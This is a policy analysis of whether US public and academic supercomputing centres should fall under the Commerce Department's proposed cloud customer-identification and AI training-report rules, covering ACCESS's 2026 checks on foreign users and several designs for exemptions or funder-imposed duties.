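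It would be odd to exempt a national centre from reporting a large run that it knows about from the project's application, while requiring a report from a company that may have to guess. Identity checks are harder to justify by parity with companies alone, because a centre may already have good evidence of who its users are.

Public machines in the ACCESS programme already have a stricter rule than commercial clouds on who can use them. ACCESS has barred people associated with listed Chinese institutions since October 2025, three months before Moolenaar's letter. An American cloud company may still be able to rent GPUs in Virginia to the same people, if no sanctions apply and it does not know of a military-intelligence or weapons use. Achieving parity by applying the ACCESS rule to commercial clouds would restrict Chinese customers far more than the 2024 proposal would.

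One argument for stricter rules on public machines is about who benefits from public spending, not the danger of AI models. Amazon makes money by renting out GPUs, whereas the NSF gives GPU time away at taxpayers' expense and then has less to give to others. Congress can reasonably want to know who receives that time, and Moolenaar asked whether any Chinese user had received it while an American was waiting. This argument supports putting conditions on federal grants, but not including universities in a rule aimed at hackers.

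### What the government can see

The government may need information about foreign users even if very few of them are a threat. The premises are:

1. Officials can't judge the risk from foreign use of public machines unless they know how much of it there is.
2. They do not know this now.
3. The proposed rule would tell them.

The House affair is good evidence that information about users matters. A committee chairman wanted to know whether the Chinese military was using American supercomputers, and his best evidence was a menu on a login page. If the NSF could have produced a table of foreign users, their employers and their GPU-hours, it could have answered him in a day.

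On 19 February 2026 the NSF told ACCESS to start collecting much of this. The executive council's minutes in ACCESS's *2026-02-24* (2026) reproduce the request, which gave ACCESS two weeks to produce a plan. The plan had to provide for the following:

- Investigators declare whether a project will include international users when they apply.
- They submit those users' names and affiliations, justify including them, and attest that they are eligible.
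- ACCESS verifies that the users are eligible before it approves the project.
- Investigators recertify the users' affiliations and justifications every year.
- ACCESS sends the NSF a list of international users every six months.
- ACCESS and the centres agree on what counts as an active account, so that their records match.

ACCESS had no convenient database for producing such a list. Staff were checking institutions by hand against the government's screening lists, and the council worried that the same university might appear under different names on different lists. One member suggested that the NSF itself certify a list of permitted institutions. A month later, according to ACCESS's *2026-03-24* (2026), the NSF asked for affiliations down to the department or other sub-unit, but told ACCESS not to delay the planned start on 1 April.

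If the new system works as planned, the government now gets a list of the foreign users of ACCESS machines twice a year. The Energy Department's laboratories keep their own records of foreign nationals. The main gap in federal knowledge is therefore the campus clusters and state pools that allocate time outside both programmes. The operators of HiPerGator and Empire AI presumably know who their users are, but no federal agency appears to publish how many of them are abroad or what they use the machines for.

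Commerce's rule would help less than its supporters might expect. A centre would keep its customers' details and send Commerce a yearly certificate containing mostly totals and descriptions. It would name users only in a training report or a list of accounts it had failed to verify. Commerce might learn, for example, that a campus cluster had 300 foreign customers in 20 countries, but not who they were or how many GPU-hours they had used. That would still be new information for many clusters, but the NSF's six-monthly list for ACCESS contains more than the certificate would.

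The visibility argument is correct that officials need to know the extent of foreign use, though they already know some of it. Its weakest claim is that this rule would show how much foreign use there is. A single survey of campus clusters might measure this better than an annual certificate from each one.

### Runs too small to matter

The case for an exemption often begins with size:

1. The rule is aimed at AI models too large for a public machine to train.
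2. No foreign user of a public machine could therefore train a model that matters.
3. An exemption would lose the government nothing.

The argument that public computing centres are too small to need covering is almost entirely right today for training reports under the interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations. No current American public machine would clearly meet that threshold, and campus clusters are far below it. That would change with Solstice, the Energy Department's planned machine at Argonne, or if the threshold fell as training methods improved. An exemption based on size would be safe for years for a university with 500 GPUs, but it would need a limit for a national laboratory with 100,000.

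The argument depends heavily on that threshold, but the government has used others. Commerce's export rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, treats computing power equal to about 760 H100s as significant. That is about 1/130 the size of the cluster in the interim test, and Florida's 2025 upgrade to HiPerGator exceeds it. The export rule had a different purpose, to limit Chinese companies' total access to American chips, but Commerce evidently believes that machines with far fewer than 100,000 GPUs can matter. The 2024 text sets no numerical threshold and could cover a researcher who fine-tunes a large downloaded model on 16 GPUs.

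Moolenaar also wrote of "advanced simulations" and data processing, not only AI. A simulation of a missile or a nuclear weapon can be dangerous even on a machine far too small for a leading language model, and a training report would not include a simulation of any size. Someone concerned mainly about weapons research should therefore want rules about who uses Frontier and for what, because the proposed training report would not address that concern.

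The small size of public machines is a good reason to exempt most of them from training reports, but not from identity checks. The Commerce Department wanted the checks in order to trace hackers, who may need only one small server with an internet connection. A batch cluster is not much use to a hacker, but one of Jetstream2's long-running virtual machines would be, even though Jetstream2 is far too small to train a frontier model.

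### Users the centre already knows

Another argument for exemption is that public centres have no anonymous customers:

1. A public centre knows who its users are before it gives them a login.
2. What it knows is as good as what Commerce would require.
3. A new duty would therefore only duplicate existing work.

Some centres could reasonably claim this, notably the Energy Department laboratories, which vet every foreign national. But events in 2026 showed that it was not generally true of ACCESS, the largest academic programme. ACCESS left existing allocations in place when it tightened its email rules in September 2025, and five months later its executive council was still discussing users whose email addresses did not match their institutions. One member wanted the mismatches fixed at once to avoid criticism.

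The council's members also agreed that the centres should vet users who came from ACCESS themselves, rather than assume they had already been cleared. This is sensible, but the need to spell it out suggests that some centres may have been relying on ACCESS, while ACCESS relied on the investigators. When several organisations share responsibility for a user, each can assume that another has checked the user's identity.

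Even the basic rule on foreign users was unclear. In January, during a discussion of training courses, the council recorded that people "solely at an international institution" could not use ACCESS machines (ACCESS's *2026-01-20* (2026)). But ACCESS's published policy lets American investigators add colleagues abroad, as Moolenaar pointed out, and the NSF, in its demands a month later, also assumed that projects would continue to have international users. The January remark may have referred only to the courses, but a centre that read both the remark and the policy could reasonably have been unsure whether to admit the researcher in Lisbon.

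Science gateways are a harder problem. These are websites that let people run calculations on a supercomputer without an account on it. A biologist might upload a protein sequence, and the gateway would submit the job under a login that all its users share. ACCESS's security staff warned that some gateways might be unable to trace a job to a person. Those gateways might have to close or make every user register with ACCESS, which would defeat much of their purpose.

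The council left gateways aside for now because their users have no direct access to the machines. The 2024 proposal would probably exempt many gateways too, since a person who can only run the gateway's own program isn't running software of her choice. But if a gateway accepted users' own code, a centre could have users it did not know at all on a machine that Commerce's definition plainly covers.

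The NSF's new requirements have made the argument for exemption stronger than it was in 2025. ACCESS should now have a name, an affiliation, a justification and an investigator's attestation for every international user. The NSF then announced in July that it would prohibit collaborations with parties that the government bars, according to ACCESS's *2026-07-14* (2026). An NSF official told the council at the time that the prohibition would affect ACCESS and that universities and centres would have to act on it. It was due to start on 1 October 2026, so it should now be in force.

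But these checks mainly establish whether a person is eligible, and Commerce wanted proof of who the person is. An impostor who used the name of a real professor at the University of Lisbon would be caught only if someone checked that he controlled the professor's university login or asked to see an identity document. A centre that already does this could fairly object to doing it twice. That is a good reason to let centres count their existing checks towards compliance, but not to exempt centres that don't perform them.

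### The burden on research

The last argument is that the rule would cost more than it was worth:

1. It would take money and staff time from research and put off some foreign collaborators.
2. It would prevent or reveal little misuse.
3. Centres could do more for security by spending the money on something else.

The checks would be a moderate expense. A centre that opens 3,000 accounts a year, 300 of them for people abroad, might spend about $98,000 in the first year, not counting software. At Commerce's rate for a manager, that is a little over 800 hours of work. A centre that gives its computing away can't recover the cost through higher prices, as a company could. CCIA warned that the cost of the checks might lead cloud companies to withdraw free services, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. A small college might similarly stop giving accounts to outsiders.

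Much of the cost would come from checking Americans because, as ITIF pointed out, a foreigner could otherwise claim to be American. CCIA argued that checking Americans made the rule unlawful, because the emergency-powers law behind it does not let the government regulate purely domestic transactions. This objection would have some force at an academic centre where nine in ten users are in the United States, but a university can often tell from its enrolment records whether a user is American.

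It is harder to know how many foreign collaborators the rule would put off. Feldgoise and Dohmen feared that training reports would alienate allies, whose developers would not want the American government to have information about their models. ITIF expected foreign users, including academics, to object to any reporting of their activity. Academic users keep less secret than companies, since they usually describe their plans to reviewers and publish the results. A team using Frontier, for example, has already told a federal laboratory what it is doing. The reports might still put off a European university that had a commercial partner or was not ready to release its model.

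Universities seem to have told Commerce very little. Friedman's *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* reported that Commerce received nearly 500 comments. The only known comment from a university is Feldgoise and Dohmen's, and they wrote as policy researchers, not as operators of a computing centre. No comment by EDUCAUSE, the research-university association COGR or an academic computing centre is known, though there could be some among the 500. If they did not comment, it was most likely because they did not realise the rule might apply to them.

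The closest statement of their likely reasoning is an objection by EDUCAUSE (2024) and five other higher-education associations to a different rule, the 2024 proposal on reporting cyber incidents. The associations wrote that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which drafted the proposal, had not consulted them and had set a minimum size for school districts but none for colleges. They said that universities already reported incidents to several other agencies, and that the agencies should sort out the duplication themselves. They also wanted CISA to accept good-faith efforts from colleges without sophisticated security teams.

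Some of these objections would also apply to Commerce's proposal. Commerce apparently did not consult universities either, and it refused to exempt small providers. A centre that has just built a system for the NSF's lists could reasonably object to building another for Commerce that defines foreign users differently.

Other objections would be harder to apply to Commerce's rule. The associations objected to keeping records of an incident in their original format for two years. EDUCAUSE said that after a breach of an administrative system, a university might have to preserve a separate copy of the software and all its data. Commerce's proposal also has a two-year period, but it mainly covers customers' details and login records, which take up very little space. The associations also wanted CISA to confirm that public universities, as state bodies, were exempt from enforcement. Under Commerce's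 rule, the same exemption would mean that private universities could be penalised for things that public ones could do freely.

In comments on a separate rule about reporting by federal contractors, EDUCAUSE, COGR and the Association of American Universities warned of a "signal-to-noise" problem. If universities had to report large numbers of incidents that did not matter to federal security, officials would find it harder to notice the ones that did. Of their arguments, this one applies best to AI training, because a reporting rule without a numerical threshold could produce thousands of reports of researchers fine-tuning downloaded models, which would not help anyone find a hacker. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, however, universities would file almost no reports, and the objection would no longer apply.

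Universities also often defend themselves by pointing out that their research is open. In February 2024, EDUCAUSE and four other associations told the Defense Department that fundamental research does not generally involve the sensitive government information that the department's cybersecurity rules were meant to protect. This is a sound argument against applying those rules to laboratories that hold no such information. It does not address Commerce's concern, which is what a foreign user might do with a computer, whether or not it holds sensitive information.

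CCIA argued that spending on identity checks would take money away from better security measures, and urged Commerce to rely mainly on programmes for detecting abuse. The 2020 break-ins at academic machines are evidence for this argument, since the attackers used stolen logins. A centre that had to choose between verifying 300 passports and introducing two-step logins for everyone should choose two-step logins. But many centres already have them, and would have to choose between passport checks and some less obvious improvement.

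Nobody outside the government can say how much misuse the rule would prevent, because the NSF has not disclosed what it found on ACCESS. If the ineligible users were mostly graduates with old email addresses, the checks would have stopped very little misuse, and the case for leaving universities out would be strong. If several worked for military universities and had used thousands of GPU-hours, the case would be much weaker, although a ban on listed institutions would deal with them more directly than identity checks. The NSF should be able to tell which is closer to the truth from its account and usage records. It could publish the number of accounts it closed, the users' countries and types of employer, and the computing time they used, without naming anyone.

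## How exemptions and equivalent duties could be designed

If the Commerce Department revived its proposal, it could cover public computing centres without imposing every duty on all of them. Section 7.306 would let the Secretary of Commerce grant exemptions, and agencies that fund academic computing could impose similar duties through their grant terms. However, the exemptions that are easiest to administer also tend to require the least checking.

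### What section 7.306 would allow

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, the Secretary could exempt a provider, a specific type of account or lessee (a customer who rents computing), or a particular foreign reseller. The Secretary would first have to consult the heads of defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The usual ground for an exemption would be that the provider runs an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program (ADP), which looks for misuse of accounts.

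The 2021 order behind the identity rules gives the Secretary more freedom to grant exemptions than the proposal does. Under the order, the standards for an exemption "may include" a finding that the provider follows good security practices, whereas under the proposal they "will include" one. Commerce therefore could not use section 7.306 of the proposal to exempt universities merely because they are educational or seem to pose little risk. It could probably still exempt them on those grounds by writing a separate exemption into the final rule, based directly on the order.

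The preamble mentions providers applying to exempt a type of account, but the procedure in the rule itself covers only applications to exempt a provider or its foreign reseller. The rule has no procedure for an association of universities to apply on behalf of its members.

Any exempt centre, even one with an excellent ADP, would still have to report a foreign person's large training run. The enforcement section would also still apply, so Commerce could penalise the centre for failing to report. This would matter less if Commerce dropped the training report, whose legal basis President Trump revoked, because an exempt centre would then have few duties beyond maintaining its ADP.

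The text is inconsistent about whether Commerce could still inspect an exempt centre. One paragraph would lift only the duties to run and certify a Customer Identification Program (CIP), while another would also lift the requirements in the section on compliance assessments.

### How an abuse-deterrence programme would work

A provider would use a CIP to establish who a customer is and an ADP mainly to check what an account is doing. For the ADP, it would start by listing "red flags", patterns that suggest malicious activity. It would base the list on the kinds of account it offers, how people open and use them, its own past incidents and warnings from others. Commerce's examples include suspicious identity documents, unusual account activity, and reports of abuse from customers, victims or the police.

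The provider would need procedures to detect these red flags and respond to them. It might watch the account more closely, contact the customer, change the passwords, suspend the account or notify the police, or it could decide that no response was necessary. It would have to train staff and update the programme as threats changed. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the programme and stay involved in running it. At a university, the chief information officer could probably fill this role.

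Much of this would suit an academic centre, because staff can compare what a project is doing with what it applied to do. They might notice that a protein-folding project was mining cryptocurrency, or that someone had logged in from Lisbon and, an hour later, from another continent. Passport checks would have missed the intruders who used researchers' stolen logins to break into European supercomputers in 2020, but an ADP might have caught them. An ADP would be harder to run on Jetstream2, where users control their own virtual machines. The centre can see how much traffic a machine sends and how busy it is, but not necessarily which programs it is running.

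In deciding whether to grant an exemption, the Secretary would consider:

- whether the ADP suits the size and complexity of the provider's services
- how well it deters, detects and responds to red flags
- whether the provider supervises its resellers effectively
- how far the provider cooperates with law enforcement by supplying forensic information
- whether it takes part in a consortium that analyses data on abuse while protecting customers' privacy

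Many universities have a start on the last of these because they already exchange warnings about attacks through REN-ISAC, a network based at Indiana University. Commerce would have to decide whether that was enough, since it had in mind a consortium that also develops shared tools for analysing data.

An exempt centre would have to send Commerce a notice every year and report significant changes to its ADP. Commerce could revoke the exemption "at any time", and the proposal includes no warning period, hearing or appeal. A centre that lost its exemption would immediately be breaking the rule unless it had a CIP ready.

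### What the industry wanted changed

Cloud companies liked the idea of an ADP more than Commerce's version of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Regulation* (2024) makes the fullest case for the idea. The think tank asked Commerce to make the ADP the normal route and the CIP the fallback. It expected identity checks to push attackers towards using American front men, or fake American identities backed by an American internet address.

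To make the ADP practical, the institute wanted Commerce to pause the one-year deadline for creating a CIP while a provider made a good-faith attempt at an ADP, publish the minimum contents of an acceptable programme, and give providers a reasonable chance to fix problems before revoking an exemption. These changes would help universities, which are slow to approve new programmes and would not want to build a CIP just as a backup.

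The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought an ADP might be more work than a CIP. It pointed out that a provider can't look for suspicious identity information without collecting identity information. The coalition asked for a timetable for Commerce's decisions, examples of suitable red flags, a right of appeal, and an exemption that also covered a provider's resellers.

It also proposed several safe harbours, practices that Commerce would promise to accept as compliance. One would let a provider treat anyone who signed up from an American internet address as a U.S. person. That would be very easy to abuse, as the institute's warning about fake American identities suggests. Another would let providers rely on customers' own statements about whether they were training a large AI model. This would work better at an academic centre than at a company, because the centre could compare the statement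 with the project's application.

A joint letter from CCIA (2024) and ten other associations also asked Commerce to emphasise the ADP and to develop best practices with the industry. The associations wanted Commerce to put the training report in a separate rule and consider limiting it to countries of concern. Under that limit, providers would not have to report a researcher in Lisbon, whatever the size of her model.

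*Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* (Kelly and Saade, 2025), a report for the same institute, contains the most detailed plan for the consortium. Kelly and Saade worked for a year with a group of mainly cloud providers, and Microsoft paid for part of the project, so their preference for the ADP is unsurprising. Their consortium would begin with American providers of all sizes and later admit reputable foreign providers and cybersecurity firms. They advised against making government agencies permanent members, partly because the public might mistake the consortium for a surveillance programme.

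Members would use federated learning to improve their detection of abuse. Each would train a copy of a shared AI model on its own account records and send back only the changes to the model's parameters, so the records would stay with the member. Kelly and Saade warned that members would first have to agree on a common data format, and that an attacker who infiltrated one member could corrupt the shared model.

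Academic centres might benefit less than companies from models that flag suspicious accounts. A new user who runs hundreds of GPUs for a week is unusual at a web-hosting company but normal on a research cluster, so a model trained mostly on commercial accounts could raise many false alarms. Centres would benefit more from the simpler practices that Kelly and Saade list, such as clear terms of use, an easy way for outsiders to report abuse, and regular measurement of how well the programme works.

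CloudBank, which gives researchers accounts with commercial clouds, would need a different arrangement. Kelly and Saade point out that resellers usually know who their customers are but can't see what those customers are doing. They suggest that the cloud company could run the ADP for its resellers as a service. Amazon or Google could do this for CloudBank, provided that the contract set out what each side should do about a suspicious account.

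### Exempting accredited institutions

The simplest exemption would cover every accredited American college and university. The Secretary would make one decision for all of them, and the accrediting agencies would then in effect decide who was exempt. Commerce would not check these institutions' users, so any checks would come from each institution's own policies, its grant terms and other laws, such as sanctions.

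New York has used this approach in its RAISE Act, a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models. The final version exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, an exemption that California's equivalent law lacks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

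The RAISE Act is only a partial precedent because it regulates model developers rather than those who rent out computers. A university usually knows what its own scientists are developing, but it may know much less about an outsider using its cluster. The Act's exemption for universities is tied to academic research, and that condition is worth copying. Without it, a university could rent GPUs to a start-up and still claim the exemption.

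Accreditation is also a poor test of computer security. Accreditors look mainly at teaching, finances and governance, so a college with careless account rules would qualify as easily as one with strict rules. Oak Ridge National Laboratory would not qualify because it is not a college, although it vets its foreign users more closely than most universities do. Empire AI would not qualify either, unless Commerce extended the exemption to consortia of accredited institutions.

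In banking, by contrast, FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, excludes some customers from banks' identity checks, including government bodies, publicly listed companies, and banks and other financial institutions supervised by American regulators. Banks get no general exemption for being small or non-profit, and the rule covers credit unions, which are non-profit cooperatives.

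If Commerce followed this model, a university that ran a cluster would still need a CIP as a provider, but it could skip the checks on certain customers. American universities would be obvious candidates. They are already U.S. persons, so the main benefit would be that a centre no longer had to identify their beneficial owners. A foreign university such as the University of Lisbon would be harder to include, because the banking exclusion is for institutions that American authorities supervise or can easily identify.

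FinCEN also excludes existing customers if the bank reasonably believes it knows who they are. A similar exclusion could spare a centre from checking its current foreign users again.

### Exempting types of account

Commerce could instead exempt types of account that pose little risk, regardless of who runs the machine. In academic computing, the most natural type to exempt would be an account for an allocation that a panel of scientists has reviewed. The Secretary would define the type, and each allocation programme would decide which projects met the definition. The reviewers would still check each project's purpose, the team's experience and the amount of computing the project needed.

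Banking has a precedent for this too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer identification programs for banks, savings associations, credit unions* (2018), regulators may exempt a type of account from customer identification rules after considering whether the exemption fits the purposes of the anti-money-laundering law and sound banking. In October 2020 they exempted loans for buying property and casualty insurance. FinCEN had found that these loans carry a low risk of money laundering and terrorist financing, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners.

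Commerce would need a similar finding about reviewed allocations, and the evidence for one is incomplete. The NSF closed some ineligible ACCESS accounts in 2026 but has not disclosed whether they belonged to reviewed projects. If most belonged to small allocations that nobody had examined closely, Commerce would have good grounds for exempting reviewed allocations.

The exemption would fail most often when the team changed. Reviewers judge the science without verifying co-authors' identities, and an investigator may add ten people after the panel has met. Commerce could limit the exemption to people named in the proposal and require the centre to verify anyone who joined later. It would also need to specify how much review a project must undergo to qualify. A panel that reads a full proposal for a national supercomputer learns far more than an administrator who approves a paragraph for a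 starter allocation.

Commerce could also define a low-risk account by what its user can do with it. A hacker usually needs a machine that can reach targets over the internet. Many clusters run jobs on computers with no direct internet connection and stop them after a day or two. Commerce could exempt accounts with both restrictions, but not virtual machines that run for months with their own internet address. Centres could enforce the restrictions through their network settings, without judging anyone's research. This exemption would not address the training of dangerous models, but the training report is meant to do that, and no exemption under section 7.306 would remove the duty to file it.

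Commerce could also exempt accounts from a single requirement. In 2025 American banking regulators relaxed the rule that banks must collect taxpayer numbers directly from their customers. Banks must still have an identification programme and form a reasonable belief about who each customer is, according to Compliance Alliance, which advises banks. Commerce could similarly drop the requirement to record a source of payment for free academic accounts. That requirement is among those that suit academic computing least, and dropping it would reduce security very little.

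### Exempting use below a compute line

A third approach would exempt centres from verifying any foreign user whose computing stayed below a fixed amount chosen by Commerce. Centres would measure use with the records they already keep.

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on advanced AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required operators of computing clusters to check customers who used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Operators would have had to find out who the customer was and whether they intended to train such a model. A California Assembly committee analysis calls these "know your customer" requirements and adds that operators would have needed the ability to shut down the resources in use.

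The same bill would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster. It did not expressly exempt CalCompute from the customer checks, but it defined a cluster as having a speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second, the same threshold as in President Biden's interim test. A public cluster the size of HiPerGator would have been about a hundred times too slow to be covered. A state-run cluster might have fallen outside the rules whatever its speed, because the duties applied to a "person", which the bill defined mainly by listing individuals and private organisations.

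After the veto of SB 1047, California kept its plan for a public cluster, CalCompute, but dropped the customer checks that the bill would have required of large clusters. The Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025), a press release from a supporter of the law, presents CalCompute as a way to broaden access to computing. The consortium that the California Legislature's *CA SB53* set up to design the cluster could still include identity checks in its plans.

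A compute threshold suits the duty to report training runs much better than the duty to check identities, because hackers may need very little computing power. If identity checks applied only above 10²⁶ operations, no foreign user of a campus cluster would have to prove who they were.

The threshold could be much lower, such as the 12 million units of processing performance (about 330 Nvidia B200 chips) in Commerce's November 2026 export rule. A centre could then set its scheduler to refuse larger jobs from unverified foreign users, which would be easier than adding up each project's operations over a year. But a user with enough time could still train a fairly large model on 300 chips, and users could combine accounts unless the centre counted them together.

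### One programme for many centres

The last design would keep the identity checks but have one national body do them for all member centres. ACCESS or a successor could write a customer identification programme (CIP), verify each foreign researcher once and keep the evidence. Member centres would adopt the programme and accept the researchers the national body had verified.

Commerce's proposal already lets a company that is "only a reseller" adopt its cloud provider's Customer Identification Program (CIP). This would not cover a university that runs its own GPUs, because the university is not a reseller and ACCESS is not its supplier. Commerce could fix this by letting any provider adopt a CIP that Commerce had approved for a group, and by accepting one certificate for the whole group. The second change would be modest, since Commerce already planned to accept foreign resellers' certificates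 in compiled form.

A shared programme could save centres considerable money. On Commerce's low estimates, a centre would spend about $16,000 in its first year on developing, updating and certifying a CIP, excluding the cost of checking users. Twenty centres working separately would spend about $320,000 in total. With a shared programme, they would spend the $16,000 only once between them, though the national body would have extra costs for coordination and secure storage.

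Banks can rely on each other's checks under conditions that would suit this design. The reliance must be reasonable, an American regulator must supervise the other institution, and that institution must certify every year that it is doing the work. When regulators issued the rule in 2003, they said a bank that met these conditions would not be responsible for the other institution's mistakes. But a bank that hires an agent to do its checks remains responsible for them, according to the FFIEC. Commerce would have to choose between these approaches. Centres would be reluctant to join if they remained liable for checks they could not see or control.

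Most of the technology for relying on a university's identity checks already exists. The REFEDS Assurance Framework, an international scheme, lets a university attach a rating to a person's login that shows how carefully it checked their identity. A national body could accept a login with a high rating from the University of Lisbon, for example, and ask for a passport only when the rating was low or missing. Many universities do not yet supply these ratings, so the body would have to check a lot of passports at first.

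A shared programme can do more damage than a local one when it fails. If the national body accepted an impostor, every member centre would too, and its store of identity records would attract hackers. The agreement with each centre would have to specify who checks new users, who watches for changes of employer and who closes accounts, to avoid the confusion that ACCESS had over who vets users. Clusters outside the programme would still need their own CIPs.

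### Duties set by funders

Universities could also have equivalent duties without any rule from Commerce. The NSF, the Energy Department or a state could require them as a condition of paying for a machine or granting time on it. The award or allocation agreement would need three main terms:

1. **Verified identity.** Every user proves who they are before getting a login, through a reliable university login or an identity document.
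2. **Declared purpose.** The investigator describes the work, names any foreign participants and asks for approval before changing the purpose.
3. **Notice of large runs.** The investigator tells the centre before training a model above a set size, and the centre tells the funder.

For the third term, a funder might choose a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. One GPU like those in Horizon, the new national supercomputer in Texas, would take about 310,000 hours to perform that many at 40 percent efficiency. Few academic projects would reach the threshold, and fine-tuning a downloaded model for a few hours would fall far below it. The funder would also need someone able to understand the notices. The NSF could pass them to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced AI models.

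Existing programmes already do parts of this. The NAIRR pilot limits projects to people at organisations based in the United States, and it asks applicants to describe their research and estimate the computing they need, which gives it a project's purpose and rough size in advance. It relies largely on institutions to know who their people are, and its published terms do not appear to require notice of a large training run. ACCESS's new checks on international users come closer to meeting the first two terms, though they test eligibility more than identity.

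The Energy Department has broader instructions for its Genesis Mission, the federal programme on AI for science. In an executive order of November 2025, President Trump told the department to set strict cybersecurity and data-access standards for outside collaborators and to make them comply with export controls. He also called for high standards in vetting and authorising everyone seeking access to the programme's resources. The order does not specify which documents to check or how large a training run must be to need approval. The department could set both in its user agreements without waiting for Commerce.

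A funder can combine central rules with local checks, as EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, does. Eligibility depends mainly on where a user lives or works, not on citizenship. In its main competitions, scientists review proposals, the lead researcher needs a job contract that outlasts the allocation by at least three months, and the team must file a final report. The centres that run the machines handle logins. CINECA, which operates the Leonardo supercomputer in Italy, asks new users to upload an identity document. A researcher in Lisbon who used Leonardo would therefore already have gone through a check much like the one in Commerce's proposal.

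Funding terms would avoid several of the proposal's legal problems. A state university might argue that it is not a "person" under Commerce's rule, but it can't easily accept a grant and then ignore the conditions. The terms could cover American and foreign users alike, so the centre would not have to tell them apart. Users could also agree in advance to let the centre share certain records with the government, which would help with the Stored Communications Act and the law on student records because both allow disclosure with consent. Consent would help less with European privacy law, which may not recognise it if a researcher has to give it to get computing time.

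The main gap is that funders can set terms only for those who take their money. The NSF can control access to the machines that ACCESS allocates, but not to a cluster that a university bought for itself. New York could write the same terms into its funding for Empire AI, and other states could write different ones. Federal agencies could reach further by attaching the duty to all of a university's research funding. A 2021 presidential memorandum on research security offers a precedent, calling for security programmes at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. That threshold would cover most universities with large clusters but few small colleges.

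Enforcement would also differ. An agency can suspend a grant or take back computing time, but it can't impose Commerce's $250,000 penalties for a missed check. It may also hesitate to punish a university whose research it wants to support. But an investigator is more likely to worry about losing next year's allocation than about a Commerce inspection that may never happen.

### One researcher under each design

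Suppose a professor at the University of Lisbon is co-investigator on a project led by an American colleague. A panel awards them one million GPU-hours at a centre run by a private American university, on GPUs like Horizon's, to train a language model on medical texts. She has her own login and can use 512 GPUs at a time. The whole award would provide about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly half the number used to train the Swiss model Apertus. Eight months later, she uses some of the remaining time to fine-tune a downloaded model to find flaws in software.

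The table assumes that the centre counts as a provider, that she is a customer in her own right, and that no exemption has extra conditions.

| Design | Does anyone have to verify her identity? | Would the change of purpose come to light? |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Yes, the centre | Not through the identity rules |
| Approved ADP | No | Perhaps, if the new work raised a red flag |
| Accredited institutions exempt | No | Only under the centre's own rules |
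| Peer-reviewed allocations exempt | No | Only if someone compared her jobs with the proposal |
| Use below 10²⁶ operations exempt | No | No |
| Shared national programme | Yes, the national body | Not through the identity rules |
| Funder's terms | Yes, the centre or the funder | Yes, if she asked for approval as required |

If the compute threshold were 12 million units of processing performance instead of 10²⁶ operations, her 512 GPUs would exceed it and the centre would have to verify her. If Commerce exempted only batch accounts without an internet connection, she would probably be exempt on a cluster but not on a virtual machine. And if the panel had approved the project before she joined it, a carefully drafted exemption for reviewed allocations would not cover her.

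The training report would apply separately under every design except the funder's terms, which would not need a Commerce rule. With a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, neither of her models would be large enough to report. Without a numerical threshold, the centre might have to report the software-flaw model once it knew about it, even if the Secretary had exempted the centre from everything else. Her purpose might be entirely defensive, since security researchers look for flaws in order to fix them. Under the funder's terms, she could explain that before she started, to someone who understood the project.
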